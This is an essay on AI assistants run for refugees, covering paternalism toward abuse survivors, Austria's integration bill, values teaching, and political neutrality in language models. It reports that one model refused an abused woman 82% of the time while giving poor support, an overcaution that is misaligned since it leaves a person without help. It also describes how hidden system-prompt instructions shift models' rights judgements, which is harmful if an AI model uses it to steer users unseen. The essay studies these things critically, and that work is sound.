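Chang and colleagues count every letter that commits her to the tracking as a failure. That may be too strict, because a frightened woman might want to send one to get safely through the night, and the researchers did not consult survivors. Still, declining to write the letter doesn't necessarily imply doubt about her judgement. Shiffrin argues similarly that courts may refuse to enforce exploitative contracts simply because they don't want to take part in the exploitation. But declining alone doesn't help her much. Llama 4 Maverick refused 82% of the time, yet averaged only 0.76 out of 3 on a scale that measured whether replies identified the controlling behaviour, countered her self-blame and treated the decision as hers.

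A model also has to detect the violence, which is harder when she mentions it in passing. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, wrote conversations in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook, and gives five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse along the way. Support workers from a London mental health service decided how strongly a model should respond. For the most serious abuse, they expected it to put the user's safety before the task. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.5 met their standards in 59% of conversations when all five signs came in one message, but in 3% when the signs were spread over 21 messages. Claude Opus 5 fell from 97% to 87%. The tests were in English and used no system prompt, so an agency's own instructions might improve the results.

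Peart and colleagues suggest that developers' rules might explain part of the difference, though their data can't show this. Developers evidently disagree about paternalism too. Anthropic asks its models to protect users' interests, while the version of OpenAI's rules that the paper cites forbids a model to override a user's request.

Informing her is the best of the four answers, but it isn't neutral. The World Health Organization's handbook, as Chang and colleagues describe it, tells health workers to assure a woman that she is not to blame and to let her wishes determine her care. Telling her she is not to blame is a moral judgement, but a weak paternalist could accept it because she presumably wants the beatings to stop, and believing that better behaviour will stop them may keep her from finding help. The AI should first ask whether she can talk safely, since her husband may read the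 phone. It can then say that the violence isn't her fault, explain what the law and local services offer, and ask what she wants to happen. If she wants to stay, it should help her be as safe as possible there.

The evidence on whether models can do this accurately is mixed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (2026), a review of 40 publications, found that general-purpose models appeared to answer questions about such violence accurately and consistently. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested models on abuse carried out through phones and online accounts, with instructions to put the survivor's safety first. Experts still rated most answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, and 60% lacked critical safety warnings (Chang et al.). An agency should therefore have protection officers check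 the answers for each place it serves.

Urging her to leave could put her in more danger, because some men become more violent when a partner tries to go. She may also depend on her husband for a ration card or legal status. *What is wrong with anti-paternalism* (Sládeček, 2024) defends Mill's much-criticised claim that people know their own affairs best, for particular situations in which a person's own judgement should be decisive. Hers may well be one, since she has watched her husband's moods for years and the chatbot has only a few messages to go on. But if she writes that he is breaking down the door, the reply should tell her to get out if she can, because there is no time to discuss her aims and she almost certainly wants to survive.

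Alerting staff without her agreement is the clearest case of paternalism, and it can backfire. Spencer and Masboungi (2025) point out in *Enabling access or automating empathy* that some countries require service providers to refer rape and sexual violence to the police. A woman who confides in a chatbot there could set off a report she never wanted, and fear of this may keep others from asking for help. The service should warn her about any such duty before she discloses more. If it tells her first and she agrees, a trained caseworker can join the same confidential chat and she still decides what happens next. She loses that control if the service messages the camp's managers instead. Acting without her consent is easier to defend if she has stopped replying in the middle of an attack, or if her children are in danger, though in that case the main reason is to protect them rather than her.

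All of this assumes there is a caseworker to call. Chayn withdrew its own chatbot in 2020 because people in crisis turned to it for support, although it told them it was only a search assistant. Hussain and Spencer advise against building chatbots for domestic violence, and especially against offering conversation to people in distress. Spencer and Masboungi would allow chatbots for survivors only where human services exist. But a general refugee service will receive the woman's question even if it wasn't designed for survivors. If there is no caseworker, it should tell her so before she waits for one.

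## What may a government teach refugees through a service they must use?

Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers only interference for a person's own good, but a government that makes refugees attend lessons in its country's values usually has other reasons too, such as protecting wives and neighbours or reducing welfare spending. These lessons are part of civic integration programmes, in which the state requires newcomers to learn the host country's language, institutions and values. Human teachers still give most of the lessons, but an AI assistant could take over much of the work. The arguments and court rulings about the courses would then apply to what the assistant tells people.

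### Austria's bill

On 25 November 2026, a committee of Austria's parliament approved a bill that would make recognised refugees and some other immigrants complete an integration programme. According to the parliament's summary, APA-OTS's *Asyl* (2026), the programme would cover German, values and work. It would generally be compulsory from age 18, with a personal plan and regular progress meetings at the Austrian Integration Fund, a state body. Asylum seekers who are likely to receive protection would have to start German and values courses while they wait for a decision. Some breaches would carry fines of up to €5,000. The fund, the employment service, welfare offices and residence authorities would share a database showing each person's legal status, education, courses and benefits.

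The three governing parties, the conservative ÖVP, the social democratic SPÖ and the liberal NEOS, voted for the bill. Ernst Gödl, who leads the ÖVP in parliament, argues in APA-OTS's *Gödl* (2026) that people who receive protection must be willing to learn the language, respect Austria's values and contribute to society. He says the fines are for people who culpably ignore their duties after a warning, with the highest for repeat offenders. In the spring, the integration minister, Claudia Bauer, had made a more practical argument, quoted in Brussels Signal's *Thousands of German language classes abandoned* (2026), that the voluntary approach had "failed spectacularly". She cited 48,000 unemployed refugees and more than 13,000 German and integration classes that people had abandoned in a year without giving a reason.

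The opposition parties criticise the government's bill for opposite reasons. The far-right FPÖ doubts that refugees should integrate at all, because it regards their protection as temporary and wants them to go home as soon as they can. Its general secretary, Michael Schnedlitz, also calls the bill a toothless paper tiger in APA-OTS's *FPÖ* (2026). The Greens' Agnes Sirkka Prammer thinks it sensible to set standards for refugees but considers the penalties excessive. She complains that the bill demands more of refugees without defining what the state must provide, and calls the Integration Fund a "black box". In Kathpress' *Breite Kritik an Sozialhilfe-Reform aus Kirche und Gesellschaft*, aid organisations add that a person could lose benefits and be fined for the same breach, and that there may be too few places on the compulsory German courses.

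The full lower house has not yet voted on the bill. APA-OTS's *Parlament* (2026) lists it for debate on 10 December. The governing parties have a majority, so the bill will probably pass with amendments. Bauer says these will not change its basic direction.

### Knowing, obeying and believing

Austrian officials use several verbs when they discuss refugees and the country's values. Parlament Österreich's *Integrationspflichten-Gesetz* (2026), the official page on the draft law, lists conveying central basic values among the law's aims. The explanatory notes to the existing Integration Act, on the Bundeskanzleramt (chancellor's office) website, call on everyone living in Austria to "respect" them. In committee, the SPÖ's Robert Laimer said it was not too much to ask that refugees profess Austrian values.

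A state could want refugees to know the law, to obey it, or to believe in the values behind it. Suppose the husband who forbids his wife to work has to use a government assistant. The table shows what the assistant could tell him under each demand.

| Demand | How the state can check | What the assistant could tell him |
|---|---|---|
| Know the law | A test | His wife does not need his permission to take a job |
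| Obey the law | His conduct | The police can act if he threatens her or locks her in |
| Believe in the value | Only what he says he believes | A good husband wants his wife to have a career, and he should say whether he agrees |

The first two messages inform people about rights, although the second also contains a threat. The third promotes values, and it rewards lying because a man who wants to keep his benefits will type that he agrees even if he doesn't, and his wife's situation will not change.

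The sociologist Christian Joppke draws the line in the same place. *Beyond National Models* (2007) describes how courses and tests spread from the Netherlands to countries with very different traditions of immigration. Joppke called the result repressive liberalism, because states were using illiberal means to make people liberal. But in *How Liberal Are Citizenship Tests?* (2010), he defended tests of knowledge, because anyone can learn the facts for a test and keep their own opinion of them. A test becomes illiberal when it probes beliefs. In 2006, the German state of Baden-Württemberg began doing this with an interview guide that officials used for citizenship applicants, meant mainly for Muslims. One question asked how the applicant would react if a grown-up son said he was gay and wanted to live with another man. German law does not require a father to approve of this. The state dropped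 the guide in 2011.

Real courses mix the categories. Since 2024, asylum seekers in Austria's federal centres have had to take Basic Rules Courses, and those who stay away may lose some benefits. According to the European Migration Network's *Early integration of applicants for international protection* (2026), the courses cover rights and duties, gender equality, democracy and the rule of law. Austria's fuller answer to the network adds manners and public behaviour. Someone who hears in one morning that he may not hit his wife and should not talk loudly on a tram may not learn which of these is a crime. An assistant could make the difference clearer than a lecturer would by labelling each statement as law, custom or opinion, or it could blur the difference further by presenting them all in the same friendly tone.

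### May a state promote its values at all?

People can't use rights they don't know about, which is a strong reason to teach the law. A woman whose husband forbids her to work may never learn that he has no legal power to stop her if only he goes to class, so there is a case for making both of them attend. Lessons against antisemitism protect Jewish residents, who have no say in whether their neighbours take the course. The state also requires its own citizens' children to attend school, where it teaches them democracy and equality.

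The objection is that refugees are adults. An Austrian who thinks women belong at home may say so without being fined, while a refugee who shares that opinion must take a course designed to change it. The lawyer Sarah Ganty adds that these duties fall mostly on people whom politicians present as a problem, such as Muslims and those with little schooling. Her *Integration as Exclusion* (2025) describes the whole enterprise as a successor to colonial "civilising missions". That is a fair description of some test questions, but less so of a lesson on how to report a violent husband, which many refugee women would want.

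Philosophers disagree about whether a state should promote any view of the good life to anyone. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that citizens will always disagree about religion and morality, so the state should not aim to favour any one comprehensive doctrine, his term for a worldview that covers most of life. But he allowed the state to encourage the virtues that democracy depends on, such as tolerance and fairness, and he wanted schools to teach all children their civic rights, including the fact that leaving a religion is not a crime. He accepted that such teaching would make some ways of life harder to pass on. On this view, an assistant could tell the wife that the law treats her as her husband's equal and that she may leave her religion, but it should not tell her that a career is more fulfilling than raising children.

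Joseph Raz rejected this kind of neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that in a modern society, people live well by shaping their lives through their own choices, and they can do that only if they have worthwhile options. A state that cares about its people should therefore support good options and may discourage bad ones. Raz even saw a case for absorbing minority cultures that do not let their members choose. But he warned that tearing people away from their community can leave them without any rewarding life, and concluded that the majority should usually tolerate a minority culture that still gives its members a decent life.

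Austrian politicians who want refugees to adopt the country's values may feel closer to Raz than to Rawls, but Raz's argument supports childcare and job offers better than it supports fines. He distrusted coercion because it takes away some of the choice that gives a life its value, and he preferred subsidies and encouragement, which leave people free to decline. A refugee whose benefits depend on attending a values course is not free to decline it. A compulsory lesson in how to live is hard to defend on either view, so the disagreement between Rawls and Raz matters less for captive users than for voluntary ones. Raz could approve of an optional assistant that encourages women to train for a profession, while Rawls would ask whether it favours one idea of a good life over another.

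### Does compulsion help?

Bauer's figures show that many people left their courses, but not why. Integrationshaus' *Stellungnahmen Gesetzesentwurf*, the response of a Viennese refugee charity, says that trauma, ill health and little schooling can slow learning, and criticises the bill for holding individuals responsible for failures that may come from poor courses. The earlier system was also less voluntary than Bauer suggested. In October 2025, a German expert council already counted Austria among the countries with compulsory integration agreements (SVR, *Integrationsvereinbarungen auf dem Prüfstand*, 2025). The 13,000 abandoned classes may therefore be evidence about a weaker form of compulsion.

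Ganty goes further and writes that no empirical evidence shows mandatory integration measures to be effective in any way. *Does Mandatory Integration Matter?* (Sara Goodman and Matthew Wright, 2015), which compared European countries, did find little sign that the requirements improved immigrants' economic position. Language lessons have a better record. Jacob Arendt and colleagues found lasting gains in employment and earnings after a 1999 Danish reform gave refugees more language training.

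The Danish result supports giving people more and better language teaching. It does not show that fines help, and it is not evidence about teaching values, because someone can learn Danish without changing their mind about marriage. The result supports only the first of Austria's three pillars, so a government that uses it to defend all three overstates its case.

Better evidence may be slow to arrive. The European Migration Network asked 25 countries about courses for people still waiting for an asylum decision. Twenty EU members and Serbia offered some kind of civic, cultural or values orientation, which was voluntary in Serbia and 13 of the EU members. Only two countries reported a specific system for assessing what their early integration measures achieve. Values courses are also as hard to test as equality programmes in refugee camps, because the participants depend on the people questioning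 them.

Belgium's *Bonjour Belgique* is a 60-hour course that trainers from the French-speaking Red Cross give in reception centres, in 11 languages, on subjects such as health care, work and rights. Anyone who completes at least 80% gets a certificate that counts towards a later application for citizenship. This reward is gentler than a fine, but a person who badly wants citizenship may not feel free to skip the course.

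### What the European courts allow

The European Court of Human Rights developed its test in cases about schools. In 1970, Denmark made sex education compulsory in state primary schools and taught it within other subjects, so parents could not withdraw their children from it. Three couples objected on religious and moral grounds. In *Kjeldsen, Busk Madsen and Pedersen v. Denmark* (1976), the Court ruled against them, holding that a state may teach subjects that touch on religion or philosophy if it does so in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", but may not aim to indoctrinate. The Danish lessons passed because they gave children facts they were likely to need, including about contraception, without recommending any particular sexual behaviour. By the same reasoning, a state's AI assistant could tell the mother in the test question how contraceptives work, but should not try to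 weaken her attachment to her religion.

In *Folgerø and Others v. Norway* (2007), by contrast, the Court ruled by nine votes to eight for humanist parents who wanted their children fully excused from a compulsory school subject on Christianity, other religions and philosophy. The schools offered only partial exemptions, for activities such as prayers. The Court accepted that Christianity could take up more of the syllabus than other faiths, given Norway's history. But it objected to the combination of this emphasis with a law that gave schools the aim of a Christian upbringing, and with an exemption that was hard to use. Parents had to follow the lesson plans closely and give reasons for their requests, which could force them to reveal their own beliefs.

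Two of the Court's points in *Folgerø* also apply to an AI service. First, a button that lets people skip the lessons on religion does little to protect them if they must first explain why, especially to the authority that will decide their asylum claim. Second, Norway argued that unhappy parents could use private schools, which the state subsidised heavily, but the Court said this did not release the state from its duty to respect pluralism in schools that are open to everyone. So a ministry could not easily defend a slanted assistant by pointing out that refugees are free to use ChatGPT.

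Both rulings interpret a right that belongs to parents, so they apply to adult refugees only by analogy. Adults have their own freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the Court is strict about forced professions of belief. In *Buscarini and Others v. San Marino* (1999), it found a violation because members of parliament had to swear an oath on the Gospels to keep their seats. Judges would probably be more lenient about a pledge to respect democracy. A chatbot that made refugees type "I believe men and women are equal" before it unlocked a benefits form would be closer to the San Marino oath than a quiz on what equality law requires would be.

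The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled directly on refugees in *T.G. v Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), better known as *Keren*. An Eritrean arrived in the Netherlands at 17 and received protection. When he turned 18, the government told him to pass exams in Dutch and in knowledge of Dutch society within three years, which it later extended to four. He missed some courses and exams and failed the exams he took. The government fined him €500 and told him to repay the €10,000 it had lent him for the courses. It later accepted that he had tried hard enough and released him from the exams, but did not cancel the debt.

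EU law gave him a right of access to integration programmes, and Dutch judges asked whether a state could turn that right into a duty. The CJEU held that it could, because knowledge of the language and the society helps refugees to use their other rights, such as the right to work. But it set conditions:

- The state must take account of each person's age, education, health and finances.
- The exam must ask only for elementary knowledge.
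- Anyone who can show that they have already integrated must be exempt.
- Compulsory courses must in principle be free, though people with enough money may have to pay a reasonable share.
- The state may not fine people automatically for failing. A fine is for exceptional cases, such as a "proven and persistent lack of willingness to integrate", and must not be an unreasonable burden.

The Dutch fines were automatic and could reach €1,250, which the judges found manifestly disproportionate. The Netherlands had fined more than 3,400 newcomers (DutchNews, *No systematic fines for refugees who fail inburgering exams*, 2025). In July 2025, the country's highest administrative court ruled against systematic fines for refugees (European Migration Network, *Incentives aiming at participation in integration activities*, 2025).

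Ganty objects that a right to integration programmes implies a choice about whether to use it, and that the judges never asked whether voluntary courses would work as well. The second criticism is stronger, because the CJEU's own test bars measures that go further than necessary. But EU law has since moved towards compulsion. Ganty explains that a regulation that took effect in July 2026 expressly allows states to make integration measures compulsory. States may also make some social assistance depend on taking part, if the activities are free and accessible (EUAA's *Rights of beneficiaries of international protection for inclusion and integration*).

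Austria's maximum fine is four times the Dutch one but may be easier to defend, because Heute's *Sozialhilfe weg, 5.000 € Strafe* (2026) describes the targets as people who skip German courses without a reason or cheat in exams, rather than people who try and fail. €5,000 could still be an unreasonable burden for someone on welfare. *Keren* also leaves the values pillar largely open. The judges approved exams because knowledge is useful, but did not examine the content of the Dutch questions on society. The ruling also does not directly cover people whose asylum claims are pending.

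An assistant would make one of the CJEU's conditions more dangerous. To fine someone, the state needs objective evidence that they are unwilling to integrate, and officials would be tempted to look for it in chat logs. A man who argued with the assistant about equality for twenty minutes may have taken the lesson more seriously than anyone else in his course, yet an official could read the log as proof of unwillingness. Austria's planned database covers courses and benefits, and the published descriptions do not mention conversations. A government that wants refugees to ask honest questions would have to keep their conversations out of such a database.

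### Captive audiences in American law

American courts have dealt more directly with people who can't avoid a message, but their rulings offer captive users uneven protection. In *Lehman v. City of Shaker Heights* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a city could refuse to carry advertisements for a candidate for Ohio's legislature on its public transport, which accepted commercial advertisements but no political ones. Several justices gave weight to the fact that passengers had to use the service to get to work and could not easily avoid the posters.

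*Lehman* allows a government to keep politics out of a service that people depend on, but does not require it to. The case concerned a politician's message, not the city's own. Earlier, in *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), the Court had let a Washington transit company play radio programmes to its passengers, even those who disliked them.

Religion is different because the US constitution forbids the government to establish one. *Americans United v. Prison Fellowship* (2007) concerned InnerChange, an evangelical Christian programme in an Iowa prison that the state helped to pay for. Participation was voluntary, but participants had more privacy and more contact with family, and they could complete classes relevant to their parole sooner. A federal appeals court held the funding unconstitutional. The state argued that prisoners chose the programme for themselves, but the judges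 did not regard the choice as genuine because the state offered no comparable secular programme.

Of these rulings, this one comes closest to describing a captive user. A refugee who chooses an assistant with religious content because no other can book appointments is in much the same position as the Iowa prisoners. But the ruling binds only part of the United States, and it depends on the ban on established religion. American agencies may promote secular values, such as patriotism or the dignity of work, much more freely.

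### When the government wants people to leave

Governments also advise people whose claims have failed on whether to go home, and they want them to go. Most European states run "assisted voluntary return" programmes, which pay for the flight and often add a grant. There is good reason to tell people about these programmes, since someone who has lost every appeal may face deportation, and leaving with money and a plan is usually better than being removed by force. But the counsellor's employer also saves money and meets its targets when the person agrees to leave.

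Laura Cleton and Reinhard Schweitzer (2021) interviewed state and non-governmental return counsellors in Austria and the Netherlands. The title of their article quotes the official purpose, *"Our aim is to assist migrants in making a well-informed decision"*. Cleton and Schweitzer found that in practice counsellors also help people who already have some wish to return to act on it, and try to create that wish in others. Working on what clients want in this way is value promotion, even when everything the counsellor tells them is true.

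In Austria, the agency that runs the Basic Rules Courses also houses asylum seekers, and since 2021 it has provided both their return counselling and their legal advice. In December 2023, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled that the law did not sufficiently guarantee the legal advisers' independence and gave parliament until mid-2025 to fix it. A single government assistant would bring the two roles even closer, because asylum seekers would ask about appeals and return in the same text box and could not tell whether one unseen set of instructions covered both. A ministry that encourages return is carrying out its own policy, and it lacks the principle of independence that aid agencies can invoke.

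Governments also use advertisements and films about the dangers of the journey to try to stop people from coming. Jasper Tjaden and colleagues (2018) reviewed evaluations of such campaigns for the UN's migration agency and found that few were rigorous. In a later experiment in Senegal, Tjaden and Felipe Dunsch (2021) showed people films in which returning migrants described what had happened to them. Viewers were about 20% less likely than a comparison group to say that they intended to migrate irregularly. But intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Tijan Bah and colleagues (2023) tracked actual migration in an experiment with 3,641 young men in The Gambia. Irregular journeys to Europe fell sharply during the study even among the men who had received no information, so the experiment could not show whether warnings prevented any.

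These campaigns reach people who have not left home and can ignore a film. The same methods may not change the mind of an asylum seeker who has spent everything on the journey, and trying them may be less acceptable. Warning people about a dangerous sea crossing may save their lives, but when a government warns them how hard life is without papers, that is closer to pressure, because the government decides how hard to make it.

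The United States quickly changed the purpose of an app that most asylum seekers at the Mexican border had to use. From 2023, they had to book appointments through the app, CBP One, and more than 900,000 people did so. The Trump administration ended the appointments in January 2025. Two months later it relaunched the app as CBP Home, through which people can tell the government that they are leaving, and it soon offered $1,000 to those who did. Neither version was an AI assistant, but the new administration was encouraging people to leave through an app they had installed because they had no other realistic way to ask for protection.

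### Assistants that governments already run

The US immigration service introduced a chatbot called Emma in 2015, and Finland's introduced one called Kamu in 2018, to answer routine questions about permits and procedures. Both used prepared replies, and neither was designed to teach values. European countries have reported websites, social media and apps to the European Migration Network, but no AI assistants. One of the apps, in Lithuania, covers residence permits, health care and jobs. Government assistants that teach refugees values or advise them on return therefore seem to be mostly a future possibility, at least in Europe.

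Adding an AI assistant to online courses for refugees and asylum seekers would be a small, inexpensive step. Finland's course on Finnish society is compulsory for asylum seekers in reception facilities and has been mainly online since June 2026. Austria's Integration Fund offers more than 70 live online sessions a week on its language portal. An assistant could answer questions between lessons and, in a system like Austria's, remind people about courses they have missed.

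In September 2026, the US government launched America.gov, an official AI assistant for the general public, with Google as a partner. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), it draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms and deadlines. Users don't need to create an account or identify themselves. The site describes itself as politically neutral and provides no information about campaigns or parties.

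That is neutrality between parties, which is narrower than neutrality between values. An assistant that relies on official sources will pass on whatever the current administration has written in them, including its views on gender or on who should leave the country. America.gov only gives information for now, but the government plans to let people complete forms, applications and renewals there from 2027. Some users could then be as captive as a benefit claimant who has no other website to use.

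Governments can also convey values they never meant to teach. In January 2024, Austria's public employment service launched a careers chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Users found that it suggested computing to a man and gender studies to a woman with the same qualifications. Refugees who look for work have to deal with the employment service, which is also one of the bodies that would share data under the new bill. A state chatbot could therefore give a refugee woman different career advice than an equally qualified man, even though the state requires her to attend a lesson on equality.

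## Can a language model be neutral?

A chatbot can steer users even when its deployer gives it no message to promote. Austria's employment service, for example, never intended its chatbot to steer women away from computing. A deployer who wants a neutral chatbot therefore has to decide what a neutral answer would look like. People use "neutral" to mean at least four things: refusing to answer, giving each side equal space, choosing neutral words, and leaving the user's opinion as it was. Humanitarian neutrality is a separate idea, which concerns whether an agency takes sides in a war.

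### One question, four neutral answers

Suppose a man who has fled a war asks who is to blame for it. In that war, the army shelled a rebel town and killed 300 civilians, and the rebels shot 12 prisoners. UN investigators have documented both.

The chatbot could decline to discuss the war. It would then say nothing that favours any side, but the man would still want an answer and may get one from a rumour. If he knows about the UN report, he may also conclude that the agency is protecting the army.

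Giving equal space would mean writing one paragraph on what each side did. He would learn about both crimes, but two paragraphs of the same length suggest that both sides did about the same amount of harm. If the chatbot divided the space according to how many people each side killed, 96% of the answer would be about the army, and the army's supporters would call it propaganda.

Neutral wording helps when naming the parties to a conflict, since "armed group" is easier for everyone to accept than "terrorists" or "freedom fighters". But it is easy to go too far and leave out important facts. "Three hundred people died in clashes" contains no loaded words, but the man can't tell from it who killed them.

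Leaving his opinion alone is the strictest standard. If he has never heard about the prisoners, an accurate answer may change his mind about the rebels, so the chatbot would have to withhold it. Even a refusal might change what he thinks of the agency. No information service can promise to have no effect on opinion, because informing people changes what they think. It can only promise not to aim at a particular change. (How large the effects are is a question for experiments on persuasion.)

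Another approach is to ask the people concerned. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides. Suppose 80% of the army's supporters and 40% of the rebels' supporters accept one draft, while 60% of each accept another. Only the second meets the standard. An agency could run such a test with refugees from each side. But approval is a reasonable test of an answer's tone and coverage and a poor test of its facts. If many of the army's supporters deny that the shelling happened, the draft with the most equal approval may leave it out.

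### Why complete neutrality is out of reach

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives philosophical and technical reasons for the claim in its title. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. A moderate view between left and right is still a political position. Doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side, as critics of neutral aid in Syria complained. No one can confirm that a system is neutral, because its effects are hard to predict and its makers' intentions are hard to know.

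Bias in the training text and in the human ratings used for training can keep a language model from being neutral. Models also choose their words partly by chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer to someone who asks about the war, and that may be the only answer the person reads.

Some answers can still be less slanted than others. A moderate answer takes a position, but people on both sides may find it easier to accept than their opponents' position. Fisher and colleagues agree, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who opposed state neutrality but thought neutrality could be a matter of degree. They also say a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible, in which nobody justifies a rule by claiming that one way of life is better than another. A deployer could check each line of its system prompt against that standard. "Tell users the legal age of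 marriage" would pass, because people need to know the law whatever they believe, but "Encourage women to have careers" would probably fail.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for getting closer to neutrality. The last column of the table is about a user who has only one service.

| Technique | How it works | If the user has only one service |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user may never get an answer |
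| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The user gets something, but may mistake it for an answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Useful, though someone else decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The user knows about the slant but has no other answer |
| Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks | Protects people whom the service might otherwise treat worse |
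| Reflective neutrality | The model matches the user's own outlook | Confirms what the user already believes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Helps outside critics more than the user |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases exist side by side | Fails |

Neutrality through diversity applies the marketplace of ideas to AI. Each model may have a slant, but users can compare several or pick the one that suits them. This has the same weakness as the argument from consumer choice, because it needs users who can choose. Fisher and colleagues add that the market did not yet offer much variety, because most models they knew of leaned liberal. An agency could add some variety to a single service by putting a question to several models and combining the replies, which they suggest as one route to reasonable pluralism. But models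 trained on much the same text may leave out the same views.

System transparency also loses much of its value for camp residents, because they can't choose which system they use. Fisher and colleagues want developers to publish a "political nutrition label" that shows a system's leanings by subject, with separate versions for different countries and languages. They expect users to choose a system with its help. In a camp, an agency could use the label to pick a supplier, and a refugee organisation could use it to object to the agency's choice.

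Reflective neutrality would be a bad choice for most of these services. A service would tell a husband who forbids his wife to work that he is right, then tell his wife that she is. It would also need a record of each user's political or religious outlook, which a security agency might want to see. Uniform neutrality is closer to the humanitarian principle of impartiality. Answers can still differ, since a Syrian and an Eritrean need different consulates, but neither person should get a fuller or franker answer than the other.

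### When balance is a mistake

Reasonable pluralism goes wrong when a model treats a settled question as contested. Fisher and colleagues asked several models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought a good model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are now old. GPT-4o also sorted the replies, including its own, and a human check of a sample found only 75% agreement, so small differences between models mean little. But the result shows a risk in telling a chatbot to be balanced about everything.

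Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked whether models are equally firm about everyone's rights. They gave seven models 4,738 prompts about the human rights of 205 national and stateless ethnic groups. They counted a reply as hedging if it brought in an opposing view, even briefly, unless it did so only to refute that view. Explaining how well a country protects the right in practice did not count as hedging. Two language models scored the replies, using instructions the researchers had developed from their own ratings of a sample.

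In four of the seven models, the amount of hedging depended significantly on which group the prompt named. The group's identity had more influence than whether it was stateless, how rich its country was or whether there were signs of conflict. Rewording the prompts did not remove the differences.

One of their examples is close to what a displaced person might ask. A model was asked whether members of a persecuted religious and ethnic minority should have the right to return to their country. It answered yes, cited international law and listed the obstacles, including landmines. When asked the same about people from another country, it brought up a minority whose members had left or been expelled decades earlier, called the matter complex and set out the arguments against their return, including the government's claims about national identity and security. The two prompts don't match perfectly,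 because the second named a nation rather than the minority. An exile who read the second reply on an agency's chatbot could reasonably think the agency was undecided about whether he had a right to go home.

Javed and colleagues assume that human rights are settled in a way that party politics is not. They acknowledge criticism of human rights law, including of its colonial legacy, but answer that people have also used it to resist authoritarian governments and foreign intervention. Even someone who rejects that answer has reason to object to the uneven hedging they found. Answers that hedged about everyone's right to return would be too cautious, but they would be impartial.

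### The same question in another language

Impartiality also requires an agency to answer as well in Hindi as in English. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* In each scenario, a government restricts a right for the sake of something else, such as public safety. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, with a mild and a severe restriction of each, set in ordinary times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. That makes 144 scenarios, or 1,152 across eight languages.

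The models wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 scored it from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most of the eleven models endorsed restrictions noticeably more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 had the largest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models could differ from each other just as much within one language. In Zulu, a Claude model averaged 1.74 and Qwen 2.5 averaged 4.30.

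A high score is not wrong in itself, because human rights law allows governments to limit some rights in an emergency. But describing a restriction in Hindi doesn't make it more justified. If an agency serves several language groups with one model, the model's answers may therefore be more deferential to the authorities in some languages than in others.

The other results are also a concern for refugee services. Models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, and were much more accepting of limits after a natural disaster. Freedom of movement, property and education were among the rights they were most willing to limit. Displaced people often lack all three, and governments commonly confine them to camps, citing an emergency. The models were least protective on the kind of question a refugee might ask, such as whether the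 authorities may stop him from leaving a camp.

The measurements are rough. GPT-4.1 both wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages, with the least reliable results in Zulu. Two people who scored 100 of the answers gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier. But Samway and colleagues found a similar pattern when they based scenarios on the European Convention on Human Rights, so the differences do not come only from the wording of the Universal Declaration.

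The language of a question can change the facts a model reports as well as its judgements. In 2023, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. They asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli strikes, and in Turkish and Kurdish about Turkish strikes. The estimates were on average 34% lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. Some replies denied that a strike had happened, which widened the gap.

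GPT-3.5 answered from what it had learned in training, and newspapers in the two languages had probably covered the strikes differently. Newer models can look up a source, which should help with a well-documented strike. Searching may help less if the model searches only in the user's language, because it could find the same unequal coverage. An agency with Turkish and Kurdish speakers in one camp could give both groups the same death toll and name the organisation that counted the dead.

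More capable models may well be more consistent across languages, and they should be more accurate about airstrikes. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values to make. A model could interpret the man's question about the camp correctly in every language and still give more weight to public order than he or the agency would.

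### How hidden instructions change an answer

Developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority over the user's, so one sentence in the system prompt can change thousands of answers. Suppose a deployer tells the model to use the host government's names for the parties to a war. A user who asks who is to blame might read about "security forces" and "terrorists", and nothing on the screen would show where those words came from. An instruction to answer only from official sources might have the same effect, although it sounds like a rule about accuracy.

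Samway and colleagues measured how much such instructions can change a model's answers. Before presenting the scenarios, they told the model in a system prompt that it was either a defender of individual rights above all else or "a staunch defender of government authority and social control". They subtracted the average score under one instruction from the average under the other. In English, the difference averaged 3.10 points across the models, out of a possible 4.

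Google's Gemma 3 27B changed the most when given instructions. With none, it scored 2.27, among the models least willing to endorse restrictions, but when told to defend the government it scored close to the maximum of 5. A deployer that tested it without a system prompt would have learned little about how it would behave with one. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 even when told to defend the government. It resisted that instruction best in English, so users who write in other languages may have had less protection.

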